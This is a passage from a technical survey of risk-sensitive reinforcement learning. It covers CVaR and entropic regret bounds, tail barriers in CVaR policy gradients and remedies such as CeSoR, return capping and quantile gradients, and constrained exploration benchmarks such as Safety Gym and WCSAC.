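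The table compares the leading terms of these bounds, with returns scaled between 0 and 1. The last column shows the ratio of each term to the lower bound, ignoring constants and logarithms, for a task with 10 states and 10 steps at α = 0.05.

| Result | Leading term | Condition on returns | Multiple of the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | √(S³AHK)/α | none | 141 |
| CVaR-UCBVI, Hoeffding bonus | √(SAHK)/α | none | 14 |
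| CVaR-UCBVI, Bernstein bonus | √(SAK)/α | none | 4.5 |
| CVaR-UCBVI, Bernstein bonus | √(SAK/α) | continuous, density bounded below | 1 |
| Chen, same algorithm | √(SAK/α) | none | 1 |

Chen's bound also contains smaller terms that are still proportional to 1/α. The leading term is larger than these only when the number of episodes, K, exceeds both S²A²H⁴/α² and S³AH²/α, approximately. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and α = 0.05, that requires about 6.4 billion episodes.

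Risk aversion requires much less extra data if it applies only to the agent's total regret and the goal is still a high mean return. *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (Bongole, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) studies the CVaR of regret, which is the average regret over the worst fraction α of learning runs. Its upper bound grows with log(1/α) instead of 1/√α. At α = 0.001, these factors are about 7 and 32. The paper's lower bound grows with the square root of a similar logarithm. The increase is small because ordinary UCBVI already guarantees that very bad runs are rare. Even an unlucky run gives the agent many episodes to learn the mean, whereas the CVaR of returns depends on outcomes that are rare in every run.

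### The exponential cost of the entropic measure

CVaR multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. The entropic measure can multiply the probability of an extreme outcome by as much as e^(|β|G), where returns range from 0 to G. With |β| = 0.1 and G = 100, this factor is about 22,000.

An action that always returns 100 has an entropic value of 100. If it instead returns 0 about once in 22,000 episodes, its mean falls by less than 0.005, but its entropic value at β = −0.1 falls to 93.1. The same failure lowers the CVaR at α = 0.05 by only 0.09. Risk-seeking agents have the same problem with rare high returns. An action that returns 100 about once in 22,000 episodes and 0 otherwise has an entropic value of 6.9 at β = 0.1, even though its mean is below 0.005. In both cases, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of completing 22,000 episodes without seeing the rare return.

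Fei, Yang and colleagues proved in 2020 that an exponential factor in the regret is unavoidable. Their lower bound was exponential in |β|H, where H is the number of steps and each reward is at most 1, but their algorithms' upper bounds were exponential in |β|H². If |β| = 0.1 and H = 20, these exponents are 2 and 40 (before constants), and e² is about 7 while e⁴⁰ is about 2 × 10¹⁷.

In 2021 they removed the extra factor by using the *exponential Bellman equation*:

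exp(βQ(s, a)) = E[exp(β(R + V(S′)))]

This is the entropic Bellman equation without the logarithm. The right-hand side is an ordinary average, so the agent can estimate it directly from samples. The earlier analysis took a logarithm at every step and allowed for the error each time, and these errors compounded over the episode. The new algorithms also used a *doubly decaying bonus*, which shrinks as the agent tries an action more often and as the episode nears its end, when less reward is left for the exponential to magnify.

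Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, found the exact exponential rate. They ask how many episodes an agent needs before it can stop and name a policy whose entropic value is within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. For small ε, their upper and lower bounds are both of order

(SAH/(β²ε²)) × (e^(|β|G) − 1)²/e^(|β|G) × log(1/δ)

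apart from further logarithms. G is now the largest return that any policy could achieve in one episode. It can be much smaller than H. In a thousand-step task with a single reward of 1 at the end, G is 1.

The lower bound comes from a task in which the agent must choose the right time step, state and action to improve its chance of reaching a good state, which pays 1 per step for the rest of the episode. Essakine and Vernade make failure to reach this good state rare when β is below 0, with a probability of about e^(−|β|H), and make success equally rare when β is above 0. To find the right combination, the agent must test about SAH of them for a small change in how often the rare event occurs.

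Entropic-BPI keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of the average of exp(β × return) and explores with the optimistic one. It also tracks a limit on how far its current policy could be from the best, and stops once this limit is a small enough fraction of the estimated average. Only the relative error matters because the entropic value depends on the logarithm of this average. An earlier upper bound by Mortensen and Talebi was looser and grew with e^(2|β|H). If |β|G and |β|H are both 10, the new bound reduces the exponential factor from about 485 million to 22,000. In a test with eight states, a version of the algorithm that never stops exploring had lower regret than earlier methods at every β tried.

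The factor of 22,000 overstates how much more data the agent needs than one that maximises the mean. As β approaches 0, the formula approaches SAH × G²/ε², the usual rate for the mean. Dividing the entropic rate by this limit gives the extra cost:

| \|β\|G | e^(\|β\|G) | Episodes relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 148 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 220 |
| 20 | 485 million | 1.2 million |

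Mild risk aversion therefore requires almost no extra data, but the requirement rises steeply once |β|G is above about 5. A β that requires little extra data in a short task can require a prohibitive amount in a long one. For regret, the exponential factor is e^(|β|G/2), about 148 at |β|G = 10. This is consistent with the factor of 22,000, because the number of episodes needed to reach a given average regret grows with the square of the factor in the regret bound.

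### Nested CVaR and the worst path

Nested CVaR can also require exponentially more data. Suppose an episode has m stages. At each stage it continues with probability α and otherwise ends with the maximum return. If the episode continues past every stage, the agent makes a final choice that determines the return. Nested CVaR at level α counts only the continuing branch at each stage, so its value depends entirely on the final choice, but the agent reaches that choice in only a fraction α^m of episodes. With α = 0.05 and m = 4, that is one episode in 160,000. Static CVaR averages the worst 5 per cent of episodes, and only one in 8,000 of those involves the final choice, so a mistake there hardly changes its value.

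After K episodes, the agent has made the final choice about Kα^m times and cannot reliably detect a difference smaller than about 1/√(Kα^m). A mistake of this size lowers the policy's nested CVaR by the full amount and adds that amount to the regret in every episode, so the total regret is of order √(K/α^m). Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, prove upper and lower bounds for nested CVaR that contain such a factor. The factor is smaller when the agent can reach every relevant state more often.

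As α approaches 0, nested CVaR becomes the lowest possible return, a goal that Du and colleagues call *worst-path* reinforcement learning. The agent then needs to know only which next states are possible, not how likely each one is. If an action leads to its rarest next state with probability 0.01, 459 tries are enough to reveal that state with 99 per cent probability. Once the agent has seen every possible next state, it can plan perfectly and has no further regret, so Du and colleagues can prove a regret bound that does not grow with K. This is consistent with the CVaR lower bound, which rises as α falls, because the failures in that construction also become rarer. Worst-path learning still takes many tries if the worst outcome is rare. If its probability is one in a million, the agent needs about 4.6 million tries for the same 99 per cent probability of seeing it, and it cannot know in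 advance how many will be enough.

### What the bounds mean for ordinary tasks

These bounds show how the amount of data needed grows in the hardest tasks, but they are poor forecasts of how many episodes a particular task will take. With two arms, 10,000 episodes and α = 0.05, the CVaR lower bound guarantees a regret of at least about 7, out of a possible 10,000. The upper bounds are also loose. In the task with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, Chen's bound at 95 per cent confidence falls below K, the largest possible regret, only after about 8 trillion episodes. The constant in Essakine and Vernade's upper bound is more than 10²⁵.

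The earlier choice between A (a sure 4) and B (10 nine times in ten, otherwise −20) is more typical. Suppose the agent knows A's value and tries B until the difference between them is twice the standard error of its estimate. This takes about 36 tries for the mean, 71 for the entropic measure at β = −0.1, and 100 for CVaR at α = 0.2. CVaR makes the estimate of B five times as noisy, but it also increases the difference between A and B from 3 to 9, so the agent needs less than three times as much data. Estimating B's CVaR as precisely as its mean would take 25 times as much. The amount of extra data therefore depends on how close the actions are under the chosen measure, and none is needed if every action has a predictable result.

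The amount of data needed also depends on how an algorithm uses its samples. *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning* (Wu, Lei and Huang, 2026) studies a form of Q-learning for nested CVaR that estimates the tail threshold and the action values together. When the goal is the average of the worst 20 per cent of losses, a loss x above the estimated threshold y gives a learning target of 5x − 4y. If the estimated threshold is too low by 1, the target is therefore too high by 4, and the error spreads to other states.

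The study trained the algorithm on daily Bitcoin prices with 27 states and 6 trading positions, and measured how far the learned values were from satisfying their Bellman equation. Better step sizes, sampling and averaging reduced the mean error by about 85 per cent with the same number of updates. Trying all the positions evenly for the first 60 per cent of training, and only then favouring the ones that looked best, was one of the most useful changes and reduced the error from 0.61 to 0.24. But the 856,000 samples were 400 passes over the same 2,140 daily transitions. The study therefore shows how to learn more from existing data, but replaying that data cannot reveal a crash that did not occur in it.

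## When does risk aversion keep an agent from finding the cautious policy it wants?

An agent can miss a good cautious policy in two ways. It may never follow the policy during training, so it has nothing to learn from. The epsilon-greedy agent in Keramati and colleagues' machine-replacement task had this problem because it rarely reached the state where caution helps. Or it may follow the policy often but not learn from it. Risk aversion can cause the second failure when an algorithm updates only on its worst episodes, as many CVaR algorithms do.

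### Learning from the worst episodes

Most of the agents described so far estimate how good each action is and then pick the best one. *Policy gradient* methods instead directly adjust the policy's parameters θ, usually the weights of a neural network. The agent runs a batch of episodes and changes θ so that actions followed by high returns become more likely.

In 2015, Tamar and colleagues adapted this approach to CVaR. Their agent runs N episodes, keeps the αN with the lowest returns and updates on those alone. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the method, whose estimate of the gradient is

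gradient ≈ (1/(αN)) Σ_i 1[R_i ≤ q] (R_i − q) Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_{i,t} | s_{i,t})

Here R_i is the return of episode i, and q is the α-quantile of the returns in the batch. 1[R_i ≤ q] is 1 for the worst episodes and 0 for the rest. The last sum is the change in θ that would make the actions in episode i more likely.

R_i − q is never positive, so the update never directly reinforces an action. It makes the actions in the worst episodes less likely, and other actions become more likely only because the probabilities must add up to one.

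In the earlier choice, A always returns 4, and B returns 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. Suppose an agent with α = 0.2 takes each of them ten times, and B returns −20 once. The worst four returns are −20, 4, 4 and 4, so q is 4. The −20 episode gets a weight of −24 and the other three get 0. The update correctly makes B less likely, but it uses only one of the 20 episodes.

### When the update vanishes

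Now suppose α is 0.05 and the agent currently takes B 80 per cent of the time. A batch of 400 episodes contains about 32 losses, and the update uses only the worst 20 episodes. All 20 returned −20, so q is −20, R_i − q is 0 for each, and the gradient is zero. The agent also took A about 80 times without a loss, but those episodes are outside the worst 20 and don't affect the update.

CVaR itself is flat in this region. It is −20 whether the agent takes B 60 per cent of the time or always, because either way more than 5 per cent of episodes are losses, so a small improvement in the policy doesn't improve the objective. The agent can still get a nonzero update if a batch happens to contain fewer than 20 losses, but this occurs in fewer than one batch in a hundred.

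Greenberg and colleagues call this a *tail barrier*. A policy has a β-tail barrier if all its return quantiles up to level β are equal, meaning that at least the worst fraction β of episodes have the same return. In the example, β is 0.08. When β is larger than α, the update vanishes unless the batch is unusually lucky. Barriers are common in tasks where rewards take only a few values. Earlier analyses of the method assumed continuous returns, so they often overlooked these barriers.

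*Blindness to success* is the result of such a barrier. Batch after batch, the α-quantile stays at or below the barrier, so the better episodes never influence the policy. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the probability of escaping within n updates is at most

n exp(−2N(β − α)²)

The proof uses the fact that a zero update leaves the policy unchanged, so the next batch comes from the same distribution and has the same small chance of containing few enough barrier episodes for the policy to escape. With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and 400 episodes per batch, a batch contains 100 barrier episodes on average but would need fewer than 20, and the chance of escaping in a million updates is below 10⁻⁷.

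The bound gives no information for a narrow barrier, since at β = 0.08 it exceeds 1 by the third update. Larger batches make escape less likely for any β above α, because the share of barrier episodes in a large batch stays closer to its average.

### The Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues demonstrate the failure in a small simulated maze. The agent starts at a random point in the lower-left quarter and moves about one unit per step in one of four directions, with some random error. It loses 1 point per step, up to 32 in total, and gains 16 for reaching the target. The episode ends at the target or after 160 steps.

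The short path to the target crosses a guarded zone. In 20 per cent of episodes a guard is there, and an agent that crosses loses a number of points drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 32. The agent can't tell in advance whether the guard is present. It loses 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points per crossing on average, which is less than it would lose to the extra steps on the long path around the zone, so the short path has the higher mean return. But in the worst 5 per cent of crossings it loses about 76 points on average, so the long path has the higher CVaR at α = 0.05.

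In one experiment, a CVaR policy gradient agent trained for 250 updates of 400 episodes each. At the start, when the agent moved almost at random, it reached the target by the short path in about 70 per cent of episodes and by the long path in 10 per cent. The worst 20 episodes in a batch were mostly encounters with the guard, and the agent correctly learned to avoid the short path. As it did, the share of episodes on the long path rose to as much as 50 per cent by about the 15th batch.

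At that point, up to 200 episodes in a batch had succeeded in the way the agent's objective favours, but none was ever among the 20 used for learning. Those 20 had reached neither the guard nor the target, and after about ten updates all 20 returned −32 in most batches, which made the gradient zero. The policy still changed a little, mainly because the optimiser carries over momentum from earlier updates, and by the 30th batch about 90 per cent of episodes returned −32. The trained agent avoids the guard but never reaches the target.

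Half the episodes already took the right path, so more exploration would not have solved this. The agent removed one bad outcome, correctly judging a guaranteed return of −32 to be much better by CVaR than the short path's −63, but then got stuck on the next bad outcome.

### Bad conditions and bad actions

A return can be low because the agent acted badly or because conditions were bad. A cautious agent should prepare for bad conditions, but it should also learn from its best actions under those conditions. The CVaR policy gradient uses only the return, so it can't distinguish these two causes. Greenberg and colleagues separate them with CeSoR (cross-entropy soft-risk), which adds two components to the policy gradient.

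The soft-risk component starts with a risk-neutral goal and tightens it over time. At update m of M, the agent uses the risk level

α′ = max(α, 1 − (1 − α) m/(ρM))

With ρ = 0.8, α = 0.05 and 250 updates, α′ is 0.525 at update 100 and reaches 0.05 at update 200. As long as α′ is larger than the share of episodes with identical bad returns, the learning batch includes some better episodes, so the gradient doesn't vanish.

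The cross-entropy component changes the training conditions. In the maze, it controls the mean payment and the probability that a guard is present. After each batch, it moves both settings towards their averages in roughly the worst fifth of episodes, so that dangerous conditions are more common in the next batch. A fifth of each batch keeps the original settings, in case the dangerous conditions change as the agent learns. The agent never sees the settings.

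To correct for the altered conditions, the algorithm weights each episode by the original probability of its conditions divided by their new probability. If the guard's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, for example, episodes with a guard get a weight of 0.4 and those without get 1.6. If the sampler could draw episodes exactly from the worst fraction α, the variance of the gradient estimate would fall by at least a factor of α, which would make up for the discarded data, but the real sampler only comes close to this.

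Greenberg and colleagues tested each component alone in the maze. With only the altered conditions, the agent still ignored successful episodes, as the standard method does. With only the soft risk level, it took them into account but learned the short path, because that path is better on average. By the time α′ was small enough to make the short path unattractive, the agent had stopped trying the long path and so had no examples of it to learn from. Starting from a fully trained risk-neutral policy also favours the short path.

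With both components, the agent learned the long path. Greenberg and colleagues explain that the dangerous conditions keep the agent cautious while the goal is still soft. This explanation is incomplete, because exact weights would cancel the extra danger on average. But the algorithm limits the weights to between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability, so very large payments can count for more than they should. This may have helped the agent prefer the long path early enough.

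The table gives the maze results, including those for agents based on QR-DQN, the quantile-regression method described earlier. Greenberg and colleagues tested these agents to see whether learning the full return distribution avoids the problem.

| Agent | Mean return | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient for the mean | 4 | −63 |
| QR-DQN for the mean | 3 | −73 |
| CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
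| QR-DQN, using CVaR only after training | −32 | −39 |
| QR-DQN, using CVaR during and after training | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

The distributional agents did no better than the CVaR policy gradient. Greenberg and colleagues argue that a distributional agent still chooses its actions by their lowest returns, whatever caused them, and then learns the return distribution those choices produce. Their test doesn't isolate this cause, because picking the action with the best CVaR in each state can also give the wrong plan for a whole episode.

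### Driving and server allocation

In a driving task, the agent follows an erratic lead car for 30 seconds and tries to stay close without hitting it. The lead car chooses a new action every 1.5 seconds and brakes hard with probability 0.002 each time, so about 4 per cent of episodes contain an emergency stop. With α = 0.01, CeSoR had a CVaR cost 28 per cent lower than the baselines'. It kept a safer distance, used the accelerator and brake less, and avoided the rare collisions that the risk-neutral agent had. The standard CVaR policy gradient had a worse CVaR than the risk-neutral agent, even though it optimizes CVaR.

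In another task, the agent decides how many servers to run for an online service. Sudden surges in demand occur about once in 72 episodes, and α is again 0.01. The standard CVaR agent ran eight servers at all times, while CeSoR usually ran five and added more during a surge. CeSoR's CVaR cost was 17 per cent lower than the standard agent's, and its average cost was 33 per cent lower. In both tasks, versions of CeSoR with only one of its two components had a worse mean and CVaR than the full algorithm.

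CeSoR requires some control over the training conditions. A simulator usually allows this, and a company training a self-driving car could collect more data at dangerous hours. But an agent that learns directly from patients or customers can't make a rare emergency more common. The designer must also know which conditions to vary, but doesn't need to know which settings are dangerous. Later remedies don't require control over the training conditions, and instead change how the agent learns from ordinary episodes.

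### Weighting rewards by the chance of a bad ending

Kim and Min (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization via Predictive CVaR Policy Gradient*, use every episode but give each reward a different weight. The weight is the predicted probability, just after the agent receives the reward, that the episode will end among the worst fraction α. In terms of returns, the method relies on the identity

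E[r_t × 1(bad ending)] = E[r_t × P(bad ending | events up to step t)]

For continuous returns, summing the left-hand side over all steps gives α times the CVaR, so the agent can maximise the weighted rewards with an ordinary policy gradient.

If an agent always takes the short path through the Guarded Maze, each episode has about a 5 per cent chance of ending in the worst 5 per cent until the agent reaches the guarded zone. The new method therefore gives each early step a weight of about 0.05. The standard method gives those steps a weight of 1 in one episode out of 20 and ignores them in the other 19. The average is the same, but the new method's estimate is less noisy. After the agent crosses the zone, the new method's weight rises to nearly 1 if the guard demanded a very large payment and otherwise falls to nearly 0.

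If the policy depends only on the current state, the prediction needs only the next state and the total reward so far relative to the threshold. A separate model learns this prediction from completed episodes. Kim and Min suggest starting from a risk-neutral policy, which also provides data for training the predictor.

The identity is exact for CVaR only if the probability of a return exactly at the threshold is zero, and a tail barrier breaks this condition. If 90 per cent of episodes return −32 and α is 0.05, α times the CVaR is −1.6, but the weighted rewards average −28.8. The agent then effectively averages over the worst 90 per cent of episodes instead of the worst 5 per cent the designer chose, although this might help it leave the barrier.

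*Predictive CVaR Q-learning* (Kim and Min, 2026) applies the same idea to an agent that learns action values, and this agent also learns from all its episodes.

### Mixing in a risk-neutral policy

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, build on the observation that a cautious agent often needs to be cautious in only a few states. A driver on an empty road can behave like a risk-neutral one. Their policy is a mixture:

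π(a | s) = w(s) π′(a | s) + (1 − w(s)) πⁿ(a | s)

Here πⁿ is a risk-neutral policy, π′ is an adjustable one, and w(s) is the probability of using π′ in state s. The agent stores all its episodes to learn πⁿ, and trains w and π′ with the usual CVaR gradient. Good episodes therefore affect the policy through πⁿ, which also raises returns enough that the tail of the return distribution is no longer flat.

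Luo and colleagues tested their method, MIX, in a grid version of the maze with α = 0.1 and 50 episodes per update. The standard CVaR gradient was zero most of the time, and the agent trained with it never learned a reasonable policy. The MIX agent learned the safe path, but it had been given the best risk-neutral policy in advance. The safe path differs from that policy mainly at the starting state, so the agent had little left to learn.

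MIX also did well in harder tasks where it had to learn πⁿ itself. In two simulated robot tasks, walking in one direction gave very noisy rewards. MIX learned to walk the other way, while the standard method stayed near the start. In the driving task, MIX clearly beat the standard method and came close to CeSoR, even though it didn't control the lead car.

The mixture is less useful when the cautious and risk-neutral policies disagree in many states. Even a well-trained πⁿ can then be a poor guide. When Luo and colleagues used a fixed, pretrained neural network as πⁿ in a lunar landing task, the agent was not cautious enough. They suggest that the network had been trained mostly on states near the best risk-neutral route and chose poor actions elsewhere.

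### Capping the good returns

The standard method discards an episode if its return is too high. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, keep the episode and reduce its return to a cap C. The agent then maximises

E[min(R, C)]

If C is the α-quantile of the returns under the best CVaR policy, any policy that maximises the average of returns capped at C also maximises CVaR. The proof divides the capped returns into the worst fraction α and the rest. The worst fraction contributes at most α times the policy's CVaR, and the rest contributes at most (1 − α)C. The best CVaR policy maximises both parts at once, so any other policy that maximises the average must have the same CVaR.

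Capping solves the earlier problem in which an agent with α = 0.05 takes B 80 per cent of the time and has a zero gradient. The best CVaR policy always takes A, so the correct cap is 4. A's capped return is 4, while B's is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 20 = 1.6 on average. Every episode is now evidence for A, however many losses the batch contains.

The agent doesn't know the correct cap. Mead and colleagues move the cap gradually towards the α-quantile of the current returns, but this alone would bring back the tail barrier. In the example, the current quantile is −20, and with that cap every return counts as −20, so the gradient vanishes again. To prevent this, they set a minimum cap, usually just above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing. The CVaR of any policy is a safe minimum because it can't exceed the best policy's CVaR, which can't exceed the best policy's α-quantile.

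Mead and colleagues also made the Guarded Maze harder. In the original, an agent that wanders for a whole episode loses at most 32 points, which is better by CVaR than taking the short path. They removed this limit, so wandering for a whole episode now costs about 160 points. The short path is then better than wandering, and an agent can easily settle for it. They ran each method six times at α = 0.05:

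| Method | Learned the long path | Learned the short path | Never reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CVaR policy gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| CVaR version of PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The CVaR version of PPO also learns only from the worst episodes, but it estimates more accurately which actions caused them. This helped, though not reliably. In a grid version of the maze at α = 0.2, the CVaR version and return capping both learned the long path, but return capping did so in about half as many steps.

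The standard method also became too cautious in a betting game. The agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with a 0.8 probability of winning. With these odds, even an agent maximising CVaR at α = 0.2 should bet something, but the standard method learned to bet nothing. Return capping achieved a clearly higher CVaR with all three minimum caps that Mead and colleagues tried.

In both mazes, however, the theoretically correct cap gave worse results than a much lower one. The correct cap in the continuous maze is about −3.7. When Mead and colleagues used it as the minimum, the agent settled on the short path and never discovered the long one. A minimum of −151 worked better. All routes that score above the cap count as equally good, so a low cap removes the early pressure to take the shortest route, and the agent tries other routes for longer and has time to find the long one.

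A low minimum didn't work in every task. In a lunar landing simulator, Mead and colleagues added a random bonus for landing on the right, with a mean of 70 points and a standard deviation of 100. The best risk-neutral policy lands on the right, and the best cautious one lands on the left. Return capping didn't consistently learn the best cautious policy when it used a low minimum based on a very conservative policy. It learned to land on the left when the minimum was the CVaR of the risk-neutral policy, but learning that risk-neutral policy took an extra 400,000 steps. MIX learned to land on the right because its risk-neutral component favours that side.

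### Learning from quantiles

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, add a term to the objective that doesn't change its value. CVaR is the average of all the quantiles below α, so the agent can maximise

(1 − ω) CVaR_α(R) + ω × (average of the quantiles of R at levels from 0 to α)

for any ω between 0 and 1. The two terms are equal, but the agent can learn them differently. For the CVaR term it uses the worst episodes, as before. A quantile has a form of Bellman equation, so the agent can learn the other term from every step of every episode.

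The agent estimates the quantiles of the return from each state. At the start of an episode, it draws a level τ between 0 and α and takes the matching quantile as its target. After each reward, it calculates how much of the target remains and finds the level at which the next state's estimated quantile equals that remainder. It then compares the outcome of the step with its earlier estimate. At level τ, an outcome above the estimate has weight τ in favour of the action, and one below has weight 1 − τ against it. A success at τ = 0.05 therefore still counts, but with a weight of only 0.05.

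Luo and Delage compared this method with most of the others in three tasks, with ten runs each. Every method used only 20 episodes per update. At α = 0.1, the standard method keeps two of those episodes, and its formula gives one of them zero weight because its return equals the quantile.

In the maze, at α = 0.1, the standard method failed again. The predictive method earned some reward at first but eventually failed too, which Luo and Delage attribute to the difficulty of learning its predictor. Return capping reached high returns but didn't take the safe path in every run. The quantile method quickly learned the safe path and stayed on it. In a lunar landing task, it also had the highest CVaR at α = 0.2 and was the only method to land on the safe side almost every time. In the third task, balancing a pole on a cart, the quantile method consistently avoided the region with noisy rewards.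 The predictive and capping methods earned high returns there but didn't consistently avoid that region.

The maze comparison may be unfair to return capping. Luo and Delage say the method requires the theoretically correct cap, which they could calculate for their maze. If they used that cap, they chose the setting that Mead and colleagues found to push agents towards the short path. The quantile method also lacks a proof that its own updates converge to the best policy from an arbitrary start. The designer can reduce ω to zero during training, after which the method has the same convergence properties as the standard CVaR gradient.

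| Method | What the agent learns from | Main requirement or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CVaR policy gradient | The worst fraction α of episodes | Stops learning at a tail barrier |
| CeSoR | Nearly all episodes at first, then the worst fraction, with dangerous conditions made more common | Needs control of training conditions |
| Predictive CVaR policy gradient | Every reward, weighted by the chance of a bad ending | Needs an accurate predictor |
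| MIX | Every episode, through a risk-neutral component | Struggles if the cautious and risk-neutral policies conflict |
| Return capping | Every episode, with high returns reduced to a cap | Sensitive to the minimum cap |
| Quantile gradients | Every step, plus the worst fraction of episodes | No convergence proof for the quantile updates |

These methods rely on the policy's own randomness to produce some good episodes, and none of them directs the agent towards actions it knows little about. Randomness is enough in the original Guarded Maze, where one early episode in ten takes the long path. In Keramati and colleagues' machine-replacement task, an agent acting at random almost never reaches the important state, so it would need an optimism bonus or some other form of directed exploration before it had any success to learn from.

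## How do agents explore when worst-case cost is capped?

The agents described so far evaluate outcomes by a single number, the return, in which a large gain can make up for a loss. *Constrained reinforcement learning* measures harm separately. At each step the agent receives a reward and a *cost*, and it tries to maximize reward while keeping the cost of an episode under a limit. If the limit applies to the worst episodes, the easiest way to comply is often to do nothing, so the agent has to explore to find a policy that completes the task within the limit.

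### A price on cost

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for keeping reward and safety cost separate. A designer who instead subtracts a penalty from the reward has to guess its size before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves dangerously, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They make the same objection to applying a risk measure to a single return that combines reward and cost. Critics reply that constraints don't remove the design problem, because someone still has to define the costs correctly. Ray and colleagues answer that an agent can learn costs from human judgements, as it can rewards, and that a cost for hitting people remains useful whatever the robot is building.

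The standard constraint limits the mean cost. A CVaR constraint limits the average of the worst fraction α of episodes, which for costs means the highest ones:

maximise E[return] subject to CVaR_α(C) ≤ d

CVaR_α(C) = min over b of { b + (1/α) E[(C − b)+] }

Here C is the total cost of an episode, d is the limit and b is a trial threshold. The second line is the earlier CVaR formula, reversed to apply to costs.

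Suppose a robot can reach its goal by two routes, and the cost limit d is 5. The long route always costs 4. The short route costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, which happens in 15 per cent of episodes. The short route's mean cost is 4.7, so it would be allowed if the limit applied to the mean but not if it applied to CVaR at α = 0.05, which is 20.

A CVaR limit is stricter than a rule that 95 per cent of episodes must stay under d. If the guard were present in only 4 per cent of episodes, the short route would satisfy that rule, but its CVaR at α = 0.05 would still be 16.4.

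Most algorithms enforce the limit with a *Lagrange multiplier* λ, which acts as a price on cost. The agent maximises reward minus λ times the cost measure. The algorithm raises λ while the measure is above d and lowers it, but never below zero, while the measure is below d. Suppose the short route earns a reward of 6, the long route earns −4 and staying put earns −32 at no cost. With CVaR as the measure, the scores are:

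| λ | Short route | Long route | Staying put | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | −4 | −32 | short route |
| 1 | −14 | −8 | −32 | long route |
| 10 | −194 | −44 | −32 | staying put |

The agent chooses the long route when λ is between about 0.6 and 7. Above that range, it does better by giving up.

### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Researchers often test these methods on OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) or its successor. Safety Gym has three simulated robots: Point, which turns and drives on a flat surface; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot's task can be to reach a series of goal positions (Goal), press whichever of several buttons is highlighted (Button), or push a box to a goal (Push).

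The robot must avoid some of the objects around it. Hazards are dangerous circles on the floor that it can drive through, vases are fragile objects, pillars are fixed obstacles, and gremlins are moving ones. Pressing the wrong button can also count as unsafe. The robot senses objects with simulated lidar, and their positions change in every episode, so it can't memorise a route. Each combination of robot and task has two levels with dangers, which gives 18 constrained tasks, and one level without.

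In these benchmark tasks, a step has a cost of 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise, so an episode's cost is the number of unsafe steps. A limit of 25 in a 1,000-step episode lets the robot be unsafe in up to 2.5 per cent of steps.

Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms on all 18 tasks. The table scales each result so that unconstrained PPO scores 1. TRPO is closely related to PPO, and CPO is a version of TRPO that recalculates its penalty from scratch at every update.

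| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost per step during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The multiplier removed nearly all the excess cost but also at least two thirds of the return, while CPO kept most of both.

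*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite after the software connecting it to its physics simulator stopped receiving updates. It made the camera views more realistic and added two robots, tasks for several agents and tasks with a speed limit. It also introduced a library of 16 algorithms.

Two of the tasks, PointGoal1 and PointButton1, recur in later work. In PointGoal1, the Point robot must avoid eight hazards, while a single vase carries no cost, according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page. PointButton1 has four buttons, four hazards and four gremlins, according to the *Button* page. Both tasks give the robot a small reward for getting closer to its target, so it doesn't have to find the target by luck.

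In PointGoal1, four of the eight constrained single-agent algorithms kept their mean cost within the limit of 25. The best of the four earned a reward of 19.0, against 26.3 for unconstrained PPO. In PointButton1, only one algorithm stayed within the limit, and it did so by achieving nothing. Its reward was −0.1 at a mean cost of 20.9, while unconstrained PPO earned 26.1 at a cost of 151.

Part of the difficulty is setting the multiplier. Ji and colleagues explain that a high starting value makes exploration safer but can stop the robot from completing its task, while a low one delays the search for safe behaviour. If the multiplier changes too quickly, performance oscillates. A controller that also responds to the accumulated excess cost and to how fast the cost is changing reduced these oscillations. However, the algorithm with this controller was the one that earned no reward in PointButton1.

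Costs are not always comparable between papers. Safety-Gymnasium's *Geom* page gives a formula in which the cost rises as the robot gets closer to a hazard's centre, whereas Ray and colleagues describe a flat cost of 1.

### Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, replaced the limit on the mean with a limit on CVaR. Their algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), has two main parts. The *actor* is a neural network that outputs a mean action and a spread, and the agent draws its action from the normal distribution they define. The *critics* are networks that estimate the reward and cost that will follow. The actor learns to maximise

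E[ Q_R(s, a) − λ Q_C(s, a) − w log π(a | s) ]

where Q_R is the estimated future reward and Q_C is the estimated CVaR of future cost. The last term rewards randomness, and the algorithm raises w if the policy becomes less random than a set minimum. This randomness is how WCSAC explores, and it has no preference for actions the agent knows little about. The agent stores its experience and reuses it, so it needs fewer new and possibly dangerous episodes.

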